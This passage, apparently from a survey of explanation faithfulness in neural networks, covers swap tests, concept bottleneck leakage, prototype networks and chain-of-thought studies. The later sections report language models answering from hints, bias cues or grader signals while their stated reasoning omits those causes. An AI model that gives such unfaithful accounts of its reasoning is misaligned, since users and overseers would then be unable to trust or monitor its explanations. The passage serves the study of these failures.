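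One response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra node seems a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation. They find it more promising to require a reason for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out. Another possibility is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

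Explanations that seem to conflict can also describe the same process at different levels of detail. Suppose a counting program first adds ears and room to get a subtotal of 0, 1 or 2, then adds the whiskers. The branching program's two answers contain the same information as this subtotal. Both are no when the subtotal is 0, only "E or B" is yes when it is 1, and both are yes when it is 2. Copying both answers therefore has the same effect as copying the subtotal. At a coarse level, both programs summarise the ears and the room, then take the whiskers into account. Some explanations conflict with this account even at the coarse level, such as one in which the network combines whiskers and ears first and adds the room last.

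### Matching any network to any algorithm

A swap test also depends on how the researcher reads a variable from the activations. The network might store the count in one unit, along a direction, or in a more complicated pattern across a whole layer. A common method applies a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the layer's activations. The researcher swaps part of the result and then reverses the function to get activations that the network can use.

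Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can
- no layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations
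- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output
- the steps of the algorithm fit, in order, into the network's layers and units
- the network solves the task.

The second condition explains why this is possible. If a layer's activations identify the input exactly, the map can compute any variable the algorithm needs, even if the network never computes it. After the swap, the map can produce activations that make the network give the predicted output, so the map itself carries out the algorithm. A toy network layer that stores only the count doesn't meet this condition, because the seal and the hedge produce the same activations there. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting it.

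Their experiments went further than the theorem by also matching algorithms to networks that could not do the task. In one test, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. With a complex alignment map, the swap test gave a perfect score even for untrained models with random weights.

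The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can only pick out variables along directions in activation space. With linear maps, the score rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But this restriction assumes that networks store features along directions, and researchers have found some that apparently aren't stored that way. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they had partly learned the task themselves.

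Another useful check is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex map failed. Researchers can also repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network, as they do with probes. These checks make a contrived match much less likely, so the theorem is a strong objection to unrestricted maps but not to swap tests in general. The checks don't solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because the explanations in that work already used the network's own neurons.

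### What an experiment can certify

He and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether an experiment can establish one particular claim about a mechanism. Their answer depends on a quantity they call D*. It measures how much information each trial gives, on average, for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If it is positive, certification is possible, and the average number of trials required is at least

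ln(1/α) ÷ D*

where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. For a 5% risk and a D* of 0.01, this is about 300 trials.

D* depends on what the experiment can observe and change. For someone who sees only the toy classifier's labels, the claim "this program counts" has a D* of zero, because the branching program gives the same labels. He and colleagues built a similar pair of networks from noisy units, one with feedback loops and one without. For every input, the two networks' outputs after a set delay have exactly the same probabilities, so observing the outputs at that delay would never distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units did so after about four trials.

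They then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on choosing the right name in a sentence, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, the researchers registered a claim of the form "some set of at most k heads is sufficient" and predicted a range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. In 89% of cases, the number fell within the predicted range.

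Showing that no smaller set is sufficient takes far more work, because the researchers have to rule out every smaller one. Checking all single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and checking all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The researchers still certified all 118 claims of this kind. Three models of the same family each recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger model each needed exactly three.

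These results show a weakness in the usual practice of testing a circuit on a fixed batch of prompts and reporting its score. In tests on GPT-2 models, this practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certification procedure accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 audits.

Certifying that some pair of heads is sufficient doesn't contradict the findings of Méloux et al., because several different pairs can be sufficient. It also doesn't show what the heads compute. He et al. point out that their certification method works for learned patterns of activations as well as for heads. It could therefore certify that an elaborate alignment map passes the swap test on an untrained model, which would be true but wouldn't explain how the model works.

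## Networks built to decide from named features

Most of the tests so far are used to work out what a finished network did. Developers can instead build a network that has to compute the named features first and choose the label from those alone. An explanation such as "cat because of the whiskers and pointed ears" should then be true by construction, as MYCIN's explanations were.

### The case against explaining afterwards

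Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly, and not for opaque models with explanations added later. The argument has four main premises:

1. An explanation added later can't be completely faithful. If it matched everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.
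2. An explanation can match the outputs and still name the wrong features. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a rule that uses race might imitate the model well, but "because they are black" would be false of the model. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use.
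3. An explanation can be correct but leave out too much. For one photograph of a dog, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same.
4. Opaque models are rarely necessary. If the data consist of meaningful features, simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending equally well.

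The first premise is too strong, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. For example, "The whiskers added one point to the score" may be exactly right. The fourth premise is the most disputable, since Rudin's evidence comes mainly from data like ages and criminal records, whereas a photograph contains only pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate on images, but thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing that accuracy.

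### What three designs guarantee

Three network designs for images and text are meant to decide from named features. A concept bottleneck model scores each named property, then computes the label from the scores. A select-then-predict model picks a passage from a text and classifies only that passage. A prototype network compares patches of a photograph with patches from its training pictures and computes the label from their similarity. The table shows how far each design guarantees the five claims.

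| Claim | Concept bottleneck: "because it has whiskers" | Select-then-predict: "because of these words" | Prototype network: "because this looks like that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Open: the whisker score can be wrong. | Guaranteed: the words come from the text. | Open: the patches may not look alike to a person. |
| Encoding | Open: the unit may register something else. | Open: the second part may register only the words' positions. | Open: nobody specifies what the patches must have in common. |
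| Use | Partly: the label depends only on the scores, whatever they measure. | Open, for the same reason. | Partly: the label depends only on the similarity scores. |
| Sufficiency | Only for all the scores together. | Open: in another text with these words, the model may pick a different passage. | Only for all the similarity scores together. |
| Route | The last step only. | Partly: the second part never receives the other words. | The last step only. |

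### Concept bottlenecks

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then training each unit to match human-supplied labels for its concept. A version of the toy classifier for photographs would have units for whiskers, pointed ears and an indoor background, and a final step that adds up their scores.

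There are three ways to train the two halves. In independent training, the second half learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of the finished first half. In joint training, both halves learn together by minimising

error on the label + λ × error on the concepts

where a larger λ makes the concepts count for more.

The loss of accuracy was modest. In identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour, an ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. Users can also correct a concept's score. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that score and get a new grade. Simulated corrections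 improved accuracy substantially.

The labels in the bird experiment leave it uncertain whether a reported attribute is visible in the photograph and whether the network identified the bird from it. Koh and colleagues cleaned up inconsistent attribute labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as having them. Training therefore rewarded the network for reporting black wings even when a photograph hid the wings. The network could do this by first recognising the crow and then reporting the usual attributes of crows, in which case the explanation "crow because of the black wings" would reverse the order of those steps.

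Later tests suggest that something like this happens. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) gave six bottleneck models synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than guessing, although most scored at least 95% for concept accuracy on ordinary bird photographs. Heat maps provide weaker evidence of the same problem. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and those for "leg colour" missed the legs.

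### Leakage

Concept scores are usually soft, meaning that they are numbers such as 0.93 and not a plain yes or no. The decimals can carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a bottleneck for the toy task has units for whiskers and ears but none for the room, and the whisker unit gives these scores:

| | Outdoors | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| No whiskers | 0.0 | 0.1 |

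With a cutoff of 0.5, the whisker unit is always right. But the final step can also infer the setting from the unit's score, so it can label the hamster in the living room "cat" and the seal on the beach "not cat". A user would see a high whisker score and a low ear score for both animals, and no reason for the different labels.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck model to decide whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but gave it concept units for only two of them. The model scored 0.999, where guessing would score 0.5. A network that received the true yes/no values of those two quantities scored 0.875.

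Joint training encourages leakage, because any extra information that improves the label prediction also reduces the total error. But leakage can occur even if the concept units never train on the label. Mahinpei and colleagues trained two units to detect handwritten fours and fives, then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two units' scores. The data for this second task contained no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%, because the scores also reflected how closely each digit resembled a four or a five.

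Margeloiu and colleagues found a similar effect in the X-ray task by training models with one concept at a time. With the concept's true value, the typical error was 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept, and independent models did about as well. Joint models with the same single concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts, so much of their accuracy must have come from something other than the named concept.

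Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the extra information in each concept score:

leakage = [I(score; label) − I(true concept; label)] ÷ H(label)

Here I is mutual information, meaning how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and H is the total uncertainty about the label. Negative results count as zero. Over the eight rows of the toy table, the true whisker value removes about 19% of that uncertainty. The leaky whisker score removes 50% because it also indicates the room, so its leakage is about 0.31.

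A model can be accurate even if its final step depends on the exact decimals of its concept scores. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that got essentially every concept and label right on pictures of simple shapes. When they replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model remained perfect, but the other, whose final step had come to depend on those decimals, fell 67 percentage points short of the accuracy the true values allowed.

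A leakage score of zero doesn't prove that a bottleneck works either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored close to zero because it predicted the label from the image without using its concepts.

### Removing leakage or accepting it

The simplest remedy is to round each score to a yes or no before the final step. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in such "hard" models, but some were much less accurate.

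| Dataset | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 labels, and even a model given the true value of every concept was right only about 12% of the time. Most of the soft models' 71–75% accuracy must therefore come from leakage. A soft bottleneck can make it seem that interpretability barely reduces accuracy when the named concepts contribute little to the predictions.

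*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a less drastic remedy: training each unit to hold only the information about its own concept. Alshami and colleagues found that a model of this kind had the best accuracy on birds, at 74%, but identified the attributes correctly only 72% of the time.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. The main example is a model that identifies birds from 22 named attributes and 500 other units with no assigned meaning. Its training included a penalty for wrong labels when the attributes were set to their true values, which encouraged the model to rely on the attributes. It was 73% accurate, compared with 48% for a leak-free model with the same attributes, and correcting its attribute scores improved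 its labels further. On average, 4.3 of the model's five largest weights for a species were on the same attributes as in the leak-free model.

This is good evidence that the model uses the named attributes. But the additional accuracy comes from other information, so the attributes don't fully determine the label, and "because of the black wings" can be true only on the weak reading. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even leak-free models can't fully explain their predictions when the concepts are incomplete. That seems wrong about the output itself, because a leak-free model computes its label from the concept scores alone. The scores therefore fully account for the label, even when it is wrong.

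### Choosing a passage first

In a select-then-predict model, a selector highlights some words in the text, and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers have often considered the highlight faithful for that reason. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows why this restriction doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

The choice of passage can itself convey the label. For example, the selector might highlight the beginning of every positive review and the end of every negative one, and the predictor could then ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether highlights contain such signals by training a classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. The classifier scored 69% for one model of film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 54% for another, whose selector and predictor were trained separately. Nothing in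 the design prevents the predictors from using the positions, though these results don't prove that they did.

The selector can also make the decision itself and pass the predictor a word that looks like a better reason for it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. Suppose "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed". The selector might decide on "negative" because of "Iran", then highlight "disappointed", having learned that the predictor responds to that word with "negative". If the film were about Hawaii, the label would be "positive", even though the review would still contain "disappointed".

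People who see a highlight may assume that the model made it before deciding, as a summary of everything the decision depended on, or that the model chose it afterwards as evidence for the decision. Select-then-predict models guarantee neither, because the selector may implicitly predict the label and choose the highlight based on that prediction, before the model makes its final prediction. These models also tend to be less accurate. On film reviews, three of them made 13–22% more errors than comparable models that classified the full text.

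Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, predict-select-verify. The predictor classifies the full text, and the selector then looks for a passage that gets the same label by itself. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the label comes from the full text. The passage is openly presented as a piece of evidence. However, the check doesn't establish that the passage influenced the original decision. "Disappointed" could pass the check even if the predictor had relied on "Iran".

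### This looks like that

*This Looks Like That* (2018), which Rudin co-wrote, introduced the prototype network ProtoPNet. The network converts each region of a photograph into a list of activations and measures its distance d from each prototype, which is the list for a patch of some training picture. The similarity score is

log[(d + 1) ÷ (d + ε)]

where ε is a small constant. With natural logarithms and ε = 0.01, a distance of 0.1 scores about 2.3 and a distance of 1 about 0.7. The network takes the best score for each prototype and computes the label from these scores. A user sees the matching patches side by side, as in "this head looks like that albatross's head".

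The matches are often sensible. For one prototype, the closest patches in the dataset were all heads of black-footed albatrosses. But Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, show that patches can be close in activation space without looking alike to a person. They changed photographs imperceptibly so that the network matched a bird's stomach to a prototype of a head, with a higher similarity score than for the real head, while still labeling the species correctly.

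Deliberate tampering is unusual, so their second experiment is more worrying. They compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if pictures came from different sources. For test pictures of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply when the network received uncompressed files, although people can barely see the difference. The network had been partly matching compression marks. Its explanation still showed two similar-looking patches of bird, and a viewer would naturally assume that the feathers had matched. Like the heat map over the cat's ears, the patches show a location but not which property of it the network used.

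*This Looks Like That* reports that ProtoPNet was somewhat less accurate than the best models of the time. This is mild evidence against Rudin's view that interpretability in vision need not reduce accuracy, though the paper suggests that more training might narrow the gap.

### Interpretable designs in 2026

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, require an explanation to come immediately before the output and to produce it by a simple operation. They also want to avoid learned concepts, because people have to name those and may name them badly. Their networks, PiNets, compute

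score = a + Σ πᵢ(x) × zᵢ

where the zᵢ are features that people already understand, such as pixels, and a is a constant. A neural network chooses the weights πᵢ(x) afresh for each input x. The contribution of each feature to the score is therefore exact.

The weights, however, can depend on anything in the picture. For the cat on the sofa, a PiNet version of the toy classifier could give whiskers a weight of 2 and the other features 0. The explanation "cat because of the whiskers" would be true of the final sum, but the network might have set that weight only after counting all three features. Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise this risk and add further criteria, including that an explanation shouldn't depend heavily on context, such as a litter box beside the cat. They report no loss of accuracy in image classification, but they demonstrate the method on an artificial task with simple shapes,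 which is little evidence of how it would perform on difficult photographs.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Steerling-8B has a concept module just before its output layer. The score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions, so users can see how much each concept added and can strengthen or suppress it.

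The model also learns by filling in masked tokens, which helps with the problem of baselines. Because its training inputs include masked tokens, masking one to test its effect doesn't produce an unfamiliar input.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap may partly reflect that difference in computation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computation. The module reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale, and the larger models predicted the concepts more accurately.

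These results support Rudin's claim about accuracy more strongly than the image models do. But the exact sum guarantees only the last step of the explanation, from concepts to output. The annotation model labelled chunks of text, not single words, so a unit can match its label without distinguishing which words express the concept. Steerling-8B also has a channel for information that the named concepts don't cover. Its small loss in accuracy therefore doesn't show that 33,000 named concepts are enough to predict text, and a complete explanation of a token may have to include unnamed contributions.

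## Explanations that a model gives in words

A network can itself write an explanation such as "cat because of the whiskers and pointed ears." In some systems, a second network writes a caption explaining the classifier's decision. In others, a language model chooses the label and then gives reasons for it. Either kind of system can learn what explanations of cat pictures usually contain without any information about how the label was chosen.

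### Captions for a classifier's decision

Barratt's system attaches a text generator to a network that identifies bird species from photographs. The generator receives the classifier's activations and is trained to imitate descriptions that people wrote of the same photographs. Those people described the birds and had never seen the classifier at work, so a generated description could match theirs perfectly and still be wrong about why the classifier chose a species.

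Barratt measured how closely the generated texts resembled the human ones. The best version scored 37.9, and a version whose generator received only the final probabilities for the 200 species scored 35.0, although those probabilities contain almost no information about how the classifier reached them. Barratt suspects that this version memorised the best description for each species. If so, the text after "because" in its explanations describes how the species usually looks rather than what led to the classifier's decision. For one photograph of an ivory gull, one version described the wings as white, another as black and a third as grey.

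An older method called Text-To-Concept has no human explanations to imitate. It compares the classifier's features for the whole picture with a list of phrases and picks the closest. For one picture that a classifier labelled "cat", it produced "cushions". Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, present a system called TEXTER that produced "whisker spots" instead. It works in four steps:

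1. Integrated gradients identify the six internal features that contributed most to the label.
2. Software generates an image that strongly excites those six features.
3. A learned translation maps the classifier's features for this image into the space of CLIP, which represents images and text together.
4. The system picks the three closest phrases from a list of about 130.

The first two steps have good support. ResNet-50 gave 83% of the generated images the same label as the original photographs, so the six features are usually enough to produce the label.

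The choice of words has weaker support. A language model writes 100 of the phrases from the label's name alone, so the list will contain whatever people generally associate with cats. In their main comparison with Text-To-Concept, Yamauchi and colleagues scored the phrases by how well they matched TEXTER's own generated images, which favours TEXTER. They regard "cushions" as irrelevant to the decision. That may be true of their classifier, but the toy classifier counts an indoor background, and for a network like that, "cushions" would hint at a feature that "whisker spots" leaves out. Editing the cushions out of the photograph and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

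In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) tested their explanations by intervention. Their software finds the ten neurons with the most influence on a label, names each one after the training pictures that activate it, and uses GPT-4 to turn the names into a few sentences. One explanation attributes the label "lakeside" to water in the lower half of the picture and "volcanoes and mountains" in the upper half. Annotators read the explanations and picked up to five neurons from a list of names. Switching those neurons off changed the label in 66% of cases, compared with 19–20% when annotators had read explanations from two caption-style systems. This is good evidence that the named neurons affect the label, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because only the new explanations draw on the names in the list.

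### Cues and concepts that explanations omit

Language models can explain their own answers, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested chains of thought by adding cues that should not have affected the answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was "(A)", and in another, the user suggested an answer. On 13 difficult reasoning tasks, such cues reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. The explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cues.

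Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked at the ordinary content of questions. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials, and none of its explanations in either version mentioned gender.

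In the full test, a second language model listed the concepts in each question, then rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. A concept's effect is how much this edit changes the distribution of answers, which the researchers estimated from 50 responses to each version. They also measured how often the explanations cited each concept. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these frequencies and the effects, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects.

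| | Questions about social stereotypes | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, so it is very uncertain. For GPT-4o on the medical questions, the plausible range is 0.05 to 0.65. Individual cases are more informative. One question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses hospital meals. Claude's answers depended most on her mental state on arrival ("alert and oriented"), which had an effect of 0.32. Its explanations never mentioned this but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

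A model can also score high despite a serious omission in its explanations. Another question is about which of two volunteers at a bake sale, a rich man or a poor man, is incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on it, although its explanations almost never mentioned the men's wealth, which affected its answers nearly as much as what the men were doing.

The method mostly changes one concept at a time, so a cited concept can look irrelevant when the remaining concepts are enough to produce the same answer, as with the whiskers of the cat on the sofa. Matton and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with correlated concepts and suggest changing several at once.

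### Hints in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models given extra training to write long chains of thought. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two of them multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity wasn't the reason for the omissions.

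*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six categories of hints on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions with and without the hints, which all pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times for the five kinds of hints that use words. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought in these cases acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

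The results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In a second method, Young accepted any chain of thought that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and had three other models judge the rest.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
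| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, so a text can name a feature without presenting it as a reason. The result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

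Users often see only the final answer and not the chain of thought. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), looked for acknowledgments of the hint in both. When a model followed a hint, the answer failed to mention it in more than half of cases, and neither text mentioned it in 11.8%. These omissions are not necessarily concealment, since the prompt asked the models to select an option, not to justify it.

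Models that work as agents also pick up information from emails, files and web pages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave models evidence of a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, before asking a question on which the two sides disagree. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, and was either a plain summary or raw material such as browser history. When the answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, such statements were rarer when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and rarer when it was raw material.

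These gaps may partly be due to differences in how much the evidence influenced the answers. Overall, answers matched the preference only 43–58% of the time. If a model ignored the evidence and took one of the two sides, it would match the preference half the time, and a chain of thought with no mention of tailoring would then be correct. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm position without the evidence, but some matches could still be coincidental.

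Researchers also disagree about whether omitting a hint makes an explanation unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they gave models more computation to generate reasoning, the models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings.

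Whether a feature explanation is true depends on what "because" means. Suppose a model says it answered B because of two facts in the question, but it would have answered C without a hint that was also in the prompt. The explanation may be true if "because" means that the facts contributed to the answer. It is false if "because" means that the facts were enough to produce the answer, since the model would have answered C from the same facts without the hint. A user deciding whether the cited facts justify relying on the answer usually needs the second meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recommend using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but not accepting them as explanations without further checks.

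### Predicting the model's other answers

Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do with related inputs, which they call counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test. First, a predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a related question, and guesses the model's answer to the related question. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the explanation. Most recent studies use language models as predictors, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses people.

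Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit of the explanation as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative gain means that it misled the predictor.

Suppose someone knows that the toy classifier labelled the cat on the sofa "cat", and guesses "cat" for the other seven pictures. Three of the guesses are right. Given the explanation "because of the whiskers and pointed ears", they might guess "cat" only for pictures with both features, and be right about five of the seven. The gain is (5/7 − 3/7) ÷ (1 − 3/7) = 0.5. The two wrong guesses are for the hamster and the toy fox, which the classifier labels "cat" partly because of the room.

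Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on descriptions of patients, employees and other people, and on moral dilemmas. The related inputs were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11–37%, but 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

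Like the reasons that Schauer discusses, the principle in that example applied to more than one case, but GPT-5.2 didn't follow it in the next one. Simulatability tests for this kind of mismatch by treating an explanation as a commitment about other inputs and checking whether the model's behaviour fits.

An explanation in words can also imply a prediction that proves correct. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code. A function had parameters named "max" and "min", but its arithmetic didn't treat them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. The proposed explanation was that the names had misled it, which implies that neutral names would make the error less common. When the parameters were named "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30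 responses. Karvonen and colleagues describe their explanations as claims about behaviour, not internal computation.

No result of this kind can show how a classifier computes its output. The explanation "because at least two of the three features are present" predicts all of the toy classifier's labels, so its gain is 1 whether the program counts features, checks for pairs or uses a series of branches.

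### Addition by two paths

A language model's account of its own arithmetic can differ from the computation it performed. In 2025 Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at around 92. Another used the 6 and the 9 to compute that the last digit had to be 5. The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got there, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

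The description is a correct way to add, so anyone who follows it will predict every sum that the model gets right, but it is wrong about the steps the model uses, and only about those. The model presumably learned the description from texts in which people explain addition, while training on correct answers produced the two paths. Nothing in ordinary training requires the description to match the paths.

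The result concerns an answer that the model gave without written working. If the model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those words become part of its input, and it can use them to calculate the next digit. A chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't do. Researchers can test whether it did by changing the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. Young describes a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who did this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. The effect varied substantially from task to task.

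### People's reports about their own choices

People also give reasons that don't match the causes of their choices. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by qualities such as the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

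Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments and, when asked for a reason, supply one that seems plausible given shared ideas about what usually influences people. As evidence, they pointed out that observers given only a description of the situation tended to name the same reasons as the participants.

Critics have questioned how much the experiments show. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the researchers detected influences by comparing many people, while each participant knew only one case. A shopper can't know how often others choose the pair on the right. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that position may have worked indirectly. If shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse, they weren't choosing by position, and their denials were reasonable.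 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts fairly well while they do a task, but do worse when someone later asks them why they did what they did.

Research on language models has used other models in the role of the observers. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the predictive gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other families. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply. They attribute the rest to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that only that model can access. But the other model was explaining its own decision and had no examples of the first model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues made a stricter comparison by training two models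 on the same data about how one of them behaves. The model that the data described was no better than the other at predicting that behaviour.

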